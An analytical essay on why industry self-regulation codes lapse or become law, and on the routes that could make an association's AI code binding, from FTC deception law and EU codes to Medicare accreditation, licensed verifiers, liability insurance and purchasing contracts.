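In June 1998 the FTC reported that only 14% of the American commercial websites it sampled disclosed anything about how they used personal information. It warned that it might recommend a law if the industry didn't improve. Companies formed the Online Privacy Alliance that year, and advertising networks soon set up the Network Advertising Initiative, whose members promised to let people opt out of some tracking.

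By 2000 the share of sites disclosing something about privacy had reached 88%. But only 20% of those that collected personal information even partly followed all four of the FTC's principles of notice, choice, access and security. The FTC voted three to two to ask Congress for a law. In October 2001 its new chairman, Timothy Muris, reversed course. He thought it was too soon to write workable legislation and promised to enforce existing law more vigorously.

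Several of the industry's programmes then faded, according to *Many Failures* (2011), a report by Robert Gellman and Pam Dixon for the World Privacy Forum, which advocates stronger privacy protection. The Online Privacy Alliance became inactive, another industry campaign closed within about two years, and the Network Advertising Initiative shrank to a handful of members. The initiative grew when the FTC took an interest in targeted advertising again later in the decade. Gellman and Dixon conclude that companies created these programmes to avoid regulation and abandoned them once the threat had passed.

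The timing fits their account, but it also fits other explanations. The dot-com crash of 2000 and 2001 bankrupted many internet companies, so an association of advertising networks could have lost members because they went out of business. Another group, formed by companies that sold personal records, closed in 2001 partly because a new financial privacy law had replaced much of its code.

The codes also have a reasonable defence. The rise from 14% to 88% took two years, and Congress could hardly have written a law and brought it into force more quickly. The promises also acquired some legal weight, because the FTC can issue an order against a company for deceiving customers if it breaks a privacy policy it posted voluntarily.

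A survey from December 2001, after the threat of a law had receded, found that 84% of the most popular websites collected personal information, down from 96% in 2000. The share that let outside companies place tracking files fell from 78% to 48%. The survey came from the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a free-market think tank with support from technology companies. Advertisers' bankruptcies may explain some of the drop in tracking files, but the survey suggests that the industry's better practices lasted longer than its associations.

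Still, a site could disclose its practices without restraining them. One that published a clear policy saying it sold everything it knew about its visitors would count towards the 88%. Many companies adopted the cheap part of the programme but far fewer adopted the expensive part, as later happened with the makers of loot-box games.

The FTC asked for a law on children's data in the same 1998 report, and Congress passed one within months, while the same industry had codes but no such law for adults' data. The children's law requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It also leaves room for industry codes. An industry group can write its own guidelines and ask the FTC to approve them, and a company that follows approved guidelines counts as complying with the law.

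### Why the outcomes differed

| | Electricity | British life insurance | Australian life insurance | American online privacy (adults) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | The 2003 blackout | None on the same scale | No single event | Scandals, but no single disaster |
| Evidence of breaches | A public investigation | Complaints that insurers report | A government-funded study | FTC surveys until 2000 |
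| Ready-made rulebook | Detailed | Detailed | Too narrow for Parliament | Broad principles |
| Government's role in the code | Little before 2005 | A party to it | None | Threatened a law, then withdrew |
| Result | Law enforces the industry's standards | The code stands in for a law | A law overrode the code | Several codes lapsed, and no general law followed |

A visible failure helped most in electricity, where the blackout revived a proposal that had been stalled for years. It wasn't necessary in Australia, where campaigners used government-funded research instead. Genetic discrimination happens to one applicant at a time, so no single refusal could have shocked the country as the blackout did. Without the research, Parliament would have had little evidence against the industry's claim that its moratorium was working.

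Harm from an insurer's AI looks much more like the Australian case than the blackout. Customers receive wrongful refusals individually, and most of them will never meet. If nobody outside the industry collects the figures, a weak code on AI could survive for a long time because nobody can prove that it is weak.

Existing industry rules seem to have affected the speed and content of the law more than whether it came. FERC could adopt most of NERC's standards unchanged. Australia's Parliament kept the moratorium's basic idea but dropped its financial limits. The privacy codes would have been harder to copy into law, because broad principles such as "choice" leave most of the difficult decisions to others.

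The British agreement may have lasted because the government is a party to the code. An insurer that broke it would be breaking a deal with the people who could legislate, so the threat of legislation remains even when newspapers lose interest. But the government also helped to design the code and publishes the reviews of it, so it has some reason to be pleased with the results. An independent study, like the one in Australia, would be more convincing.

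Whether a sector's rules lead to law also depends on what the industry wants. Careful utilities wanted protection from careless ones, as did the nuclear operators behind INPO. An insurer that quietly uses a genetic test mostly harms the applicant and gains only a small advantage over its rivals, so those rivals have less reason to ask for a law against the practice.

These three industries can't show how often codes lead to law. They are well known partly because something happened in them, and historians are less likely to write about a code that kept a law away for 40 years. To estimate the rate, a researcher would have to list every industry that a government had threatened with regulation, including those that wrote no code, and follow them all for perhaps ten years. With only three hand-picked industries and at least four possible explanations, almost any explanation can be made to fit.

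The answer also depends on when one looks. By 2002, the electricity industry had relied on voluntary standards instead of law for 34 years, and an observer might have thought the arrangement permanent. The British government will next review its agreement with insurers in 2028, when many more applicants will have had a genetic test.

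## What could make an association's AI code binding?

An association's code can be binding without new legislation, because people outside the association may already be able to punish a member that breaks it. In the example of the ten health insurers, a member gains $3m a year by dropping its clinical review and loses at most $5m by leaving, so the association has to catch more than 60% of breaches to deter them. Outsiders can raise that penalty, make breaches easier to detect, or bring more companies under the code.

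### Deception law

An American company may ignore its association's code, but it can't tell customers that it follows the code when it doesn't. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business conduct. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a material statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Suppose a chain of clinics says on its website that a doctor checks every prescription its AI drafts. If no doctor does, the FTC can act, even though no law required the check.

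The FTC has used deception law to enforce voluntary promises made by both companies and certifiers. In January 2014 it announced settlements with 12 companies that claimed to belong to Safe Harbor, a voluntary programme for handling Europeans' personal data, although they had let their certificates lapse. Later that year TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, agreed to pay $200,000 after the FTC accused it of skipping more than 1,000 annual checks.

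AI products are not exempt from FTC enforcement. Sayyed (2026), in comments for the think tank TechFreedom, lists FTC cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado over claims about how well their AI worked. A case about an association's AI code would be new, but the legal argument would be much the same.

The main weakness is that companies choose what to promise. "A clinician reads every refusal" is what Sayyed calls an "express, falsifiable" claim, but a cautious lawyer will prefer "We are committed to responsible AI," which can't be proved false. An association could require every member to publish the specific promise word for word, though some companies might then refuse to join.

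The FTC also has no authority over banks, little over non-profit hospitals, and only limited authority over insurers, which the states regulate. Bank regulators, insurance commissioners and state attorneys general can bring similar cases if they choose to. Even where the FTC has authority, it usually can't fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking the order that follows.

A badly written code could get an association's members into legal trouble. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that companies may be acting deceptively if they steer an AI system's output contrary to what customers reasonably expect, even if they do it to comply with a state law (reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). Complying with a private code is unlikely to be a better excuse.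 If a banking association wanted members' chatbots to withhold answers about risky investments, it should also have members tell customers that the chatbots do this.

### European codes

Article 95 of the EU's AI Act, *Codes of Conduct for Voluntary Application of Specific Requirements*, directs member states and the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the Act, to encourage and help deployers or their associations to write codes. The codes should have clear objectives and ways to measure progress. They can cover subjects such as staff training and harm to vulnerable people.

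A 2026 amendment requires officials to consider the needs of slightly larger companies as well as small ones, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 95*, which prints the old and new wording. The article still provides for no monitor or penalty, so a hospital association that wrote an Article 95 code would gain no new power over its members.

Codes under the EU's data protection regulation are stronger. They work roughly as follows.

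1. An association writes a code that explains how its members will meet the regulation's requirements.
2. The national data protection authority approves it.
3. The authority accredits a monitoring body. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2021) says that every code for private organisations must have one, with expertise in the subject.
4. If a member breaks the code, the monitor can suspend or exclude it, and has to tell the authority. The authority can then investigate the member for breaking the regulation itself.

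Few associations have had a code approved. The regulation has applied since May 2018, but a map by the French regulator, CNIL's *GDPR codes of conduct* (2026), shows only about 20 approved codes across Europe in January 2026. One belongs to UNESPA, the Spanish insurers' association. The official register, EDPB's *Codes of conduct*, has 39 entries, but some are only requirements for accrediting monitors. A likely reason is that companies have to obey the regulation anyway, so a code adds the cost of a monitor for only modest benefits.

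The monitors also vary in how independent they look. The EDPB register lists KPMG's advisory business as the monitor for the Polish Hospital Federation's code, whereas the Dutch grid operators' association monitors its own code. An authority must accredit internal monitors too, but an internal monitor's staff would still be judging the companies that fund their employer.

### What signing the labelling code gives a deployer

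A newer European code is backed by a legal duty. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required deployers to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, published in June, explains how to comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission has judged it adequate.

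According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, a deployer that signs and follows the code can rely on it to show that it meets its duties under Article 50. One that doesn't sign has to show this in some other way, perhaps by comparing its own measures with the code's, and may get more requests for information from regulators. A signatory must accept every commitment in the deployers' section. It may withdraw at any time, but it then loses the benefits of signing and still has to meet its Article 50 duties.

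A company can usually escape a trade association's code by leaving the association, as members of the American Chemistry Council can. But a newspaper that withdraws from the labelling code must still label its deepfakes, because Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires it. A large company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15m or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Of these, 219 had signed the deployers' section, including Lufthansa, the energy company Iberdrola and the National Bank of Romania. This is a tiny share of the European companies that publish AI-generated material. But low uptake matters less here than it would for an ordinary code, because non-signatories have the same legal duty.

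Embuild, the Belgian construction association, also signed. Its signature presumably covers what Embuild itself publishes and not the work of thousands of builders.

An association can't create this arrangement alone, because a legislature must first impose the duty. Labelling is also cheap compared with employing clinicians to review refusals. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI, which cover some medical devices and the pricing of health insurance, would be more relevant to hospitals and insurers. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has delayed these requirements to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. They also worry that the Act gives AI providers so much discretion, and industry so large a role in writing standards, that the limits on AI agents could end up weak.

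### Medicare's private inspectors

American hospitals take accreditation seriously largely because it can help them qualify for Medicare payments. The law treats a hospital that passes an approved private accreditor's inspection as meeting Medicare's health and safety conditions for payment ("deemed status"). There are nine approved accreditors, according to a memo from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2026). They oversee more than 9,000 hospitals and other providers, according to a press release from the agency (CMS, 2026).

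CMS approves an accreditor for up to six years, after checking that its standards are at least as strict as Medicare's. It has also checked accreditors' inspections by sending state inspectors to some hospitals that had recently passed. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) reports that in 42% of these checks in the 2019 fiscal year, the state found at least one deficiency that the accreditor hadn't cited and that was serious enough to limit the hospital's ability to give adequate care or to harm patients' health and safety.

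The 42% figure probably somewhat overstates how badly the accreditors did. A single missed deficiency counts against the whole inspection, two competent inspectors can disagree, and a hospital can get worse between visits. The figure for home health agencies was only 8%, so private inspection doesn't have to fail this often. Still, the accreditors' business practices give reason to doubt their rigor. Some let facilities choose periods when they would not be inspected, and some sold practice inspections to the hospitals they would later judge. A few facilities kept their accreditation after Medicare had removed them from the program.

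New rules that take effect in June 2027 ban practice inspections before a first inspection and in the year before a renewal, and require accreditors to withdraw accreditation from anyone Medicare expels. Government inspectors will also watch accreditors at work instead of inspecting hospitals again afterwards. This removes the problem of hospitals changing between visits, but accreditors may well be more thorough when they are being watched.

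Medicare's approach could give an AI code a great deal of force, but the Joint Commission's current AI certificate has no effect on Medicare payment. The Joint Commission could add AI rules to its ordinary accreditation, since accreditors may ask for more than Medicare does, but a hospital that disliked the rules could switch to another accreditor or ask for a state inspection. To bind every hospital that wants Medicare's money, CMS would have to put an AI requirement into Medicare's own conditions, perhaps using wording supplied by an association.

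### Licensed overseers for AI

Several American legislatures have considered something similar for AI. The private inspectors in these plans are usually called independent verification organisations.

| Place | What it has done | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Told a state agency to designate private verifiers | Signed in September 2026; the agency has until January 2028 to set criteria |
| Virginia | Ordered a study of whether to create such a system | Signed in April 2026 |
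| Illinois | Required large frontier developers to have independent audits | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| Congress | Would license verifiers to audit large frontier developers | A discussion draft in July 2026 |

DLA Piper (2026) describes the Illinois law and the federal draft, which both concern AI labs. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Virginia Becomes First State to Legislate Toward Independent AI Safety Verification* stresses that Virginia has only authorised a study.

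California's law, SB 813, is the most relevant to adopters because it also covers companies that deploy or operate AI. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* summarises an earlier, stronger version that would have created a state commission on AI safety. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves that work to an existing agency and says that nobody has to hire a verifier.

A company might hire an auditor anyway because the audit could help it in court. If a patient sues a hospital over harm from its AI, an audit against a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A jury could therefore give the hospital credit for the audit and still find it liable.

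This seems a sensible compromise. If an audit decided the case, patients could lose their claims because an inspector had been lazy, and Medicare's record suggests that many inspectors would be. But hospitals have less reason to pay for an audit if it helps them less in court.

The objection about who pays the inspector applies here too. California lets verifiers charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for passing, but a strict verifier can still lose next year's business to a lenient one. The state can suspend or drop a verifier for conflicts of interest or bad work. But it would need something like Medicare's repeat inspections to notice bad work, and the law doesn't require them.

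Licensing verifiers also raises a political objection. Federal health officials attacked the Coalition for Health AI for looking like a government-backed regulator, and a licensed verifier really would have the government's backing. The California agency must publish a statement that its criteria aren't an endorsement of any AI system, but that might not do much to reassure a start-up that couldn't afford an audit.

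### Insurance

A liability insurer pays when somebody successfully sues its customer. It can refuse to cover a hospital that lacks certain safeguards, charge it more, inspect it, or investigate after an accident and decline to pay. These powers are strong, but insurance also causes moral hazard, because a hospital that won't have to pay for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them. Trout argues that insurance makes companies safer only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

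Suppose having a radiologist check a hospital's scan-reading AI costs $3m a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $25m lawsuit from 20% to 5%. Assume the hospital pays the same insurance premium with or without the check.

| Type of cover | Expected cost to the hospital of dropping the check | Does it save money by dropping it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for AI losses with no conditions | $0 | Yes |
| Excludes AI losses | $3.75m | No |
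| Pays only if the check was in place | $5m | No |

Conditional cover gives the strongest incentive because a hospital that drops the check loses its protection. An exclusion is better than unconditional cover because the hospital has to pay for its own mistakes, but it works less well for a hospital that would go bankrupt before paying in full. For a hospital with only $16m to lose, dropping the check costs $2.4m under an exclusion and $3.2m under conditional cover, so it would drop the check under the exclusion but keep it under conditional cover.

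Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes for which customers can't easily punish companies, and less with small risks and faulty products, where market pressure already helps. Even for those catastrophes, liability insurers have to resist undercutting one another. Critics of the idea have documented insurers that charged too little to win market share, or that encouraged box-ticking. If one liability insurer requires a radiologist's check and another doesn't, a careless hospital will buy from the second. For AI developers, Trout proposes a legal mandate that encourages a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders.

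A small market in conditional cover exists. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get a policy based on a certificate called AIUC-1, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, and the policy covers what the agents do after customers deploy them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, wrote the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance. It profits from certifying more companies but could lose money if certified agents fail.

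Most recent changes to insurance cover for AI in the United States have been exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, "arising out of" generative AI. A 2025 exclusion from the insurer Berkley, for policies that protect directors and professionals, is broader still. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it applies even to an insured customer's failure to spot somebody else's AI-generated content.

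Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains why liability insurers are nervous about AI. A badly adjusted AI camera on a production line can pass an entire run of defective goods, turning one mistake into thousands of identical claims. Insurers usually rely on their customers having accidents at different times, but if 500 hospitals use the same scan-reading model, one bad update could hurt patients at all of them in the same week.

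By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, according to a news report cited in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal". But Insurance Journal reported in July that nobody yet knew how many insurers would use the exclusions, partly because customers might take their business elsewhere. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are instead explicitly covering AI in their policies.

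An association should prefer insurance that is conditional on following its code to insurance that excludes AI altogether. A blanket exclusion applies equally to hospitals that follow the code and hospitals that don't, so it gives nobody a reason to join. It may also be hard to interpret. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warning of "real confusion and uncertainty". Verisk could write another optional form that restores cover for companies that pass an audit against their association's code. But insurers would want evidence that the code reduces claims, which new codes don't have.

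### Purchasing

A large customer can write a code into its contracts and stop buying from a supplier that breaks it. The customer doesn't need the association's permission, and it can demand the right to inspect the supplier.

Cloud computing shows how a law can encourage this. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a company may hire only data processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and a cloud provider can use an approved code to help show that it does. According to JD Supra's *First EU-wide Codes of Conduct for Cloud services*, the two cloud codes are meant to reassure customers as well as to show compliance. The EDPB register lists three accredited monitors for one of them, all outside companies or laboratories. A small business that could never inspect a data centre can instead ask for adherence to a code. It isn't clear how many customers refuse to buy without it.

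Pressure from buyers works best when the supplier's mistakes hurt the buyer. A bank that leases a fraud detector wants one that works. The incentive is weaker in health insurance, because many large American employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. If the insurer's AI wrongly refuses a $50,000 operation, the employer saves $50,000. The employer may still demand clinical review, because sick and angry workers also cost it money, but it isn't an obvious advocate for patients.

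Small buyers also cannot get any supplier to rewrite a contract for them. They could agree to boycott suppliers that refuse, but such an agreement among competitors raises the competition-law risks described earlier. It would be safer for the association to publish model contract terms and let each buyer decide whether to use them.

### What each route does for the ten insurers

| Route | Detection | Penalty | Outsiders |
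|---|---|---|---|
| Deception law | Little change | Rises | May increase, because joining becomes riskier |
| Monitored code | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| Code with a legal duty beneath it | Depends on the regulator | Rises | Matter less, because the duty binds them too |
| Delegated approval | Depends on the inspector | Rises a lot | Almost none, if approval is the only way to get paid |
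| Liability insurance | Rises, especially after a claim | Rises | Fall, if cover depends on the code |
| Purchasing | Rises, if the buyer can inspect | Rises | Fall, if the contracts are valuable |

A monitor by itself may not be enough. If it caught half of all breaches and the penalty stayed at $5m, an insurer that dropped its review would expect to lose $2.5m and gain $3m. Suppose a deception case would cost the insurer another $10m in legal fees, refunds and lost customers. Resigning from the association wouldn't avoid that cost, because the insurer would already have made the false claim. The total penalty would then be $15m, so catching just over one breach in five would be enough to deter the insurer.

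Delegated approval could be a stronger deterrent. If losing its approval cost an insurer $50m, a detection rate just above 6% would be enough. But a regulator may hesitate to shut out an insurer with a million patients.

With liability insurance, the association doesn't have to catch the breach itself. If a lawsuit were as likely as the hospital's, a health insurer that dropped its review and lost its own liability cover would face an expected cost of $5m, more than it gained by dropping the review. But that cost comes only from patients who sue, so insurance would do little about wrongful refusals that nobody challenges.

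Customers' purchasing requirements are the most promising way to deal with outsiders without a new law. In the example with seven members and three outsiders, each outsider gains $3m by dropping its review instead of joining and keeping it. If employers whose contracts bring each outsider $5m in profit made the code a condition of those contracts, all three would do better to join. If they then kept their reviews, each of the original seven would save the $3m a year that the outsiders had been costing it.

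These calculations hold only if somebody can recognise a breach. An insurer that cuts its clinicians' reviews from ten minutes to one saves $3.6m and bears $1m of the harm, so it gains $2.6m. Every file still carries a signature. If the monitor, the accreditor, the liability insurer and the employer all check only for signatures, the chance of detection is zero, and even a $50m penalty won't deter anyone.
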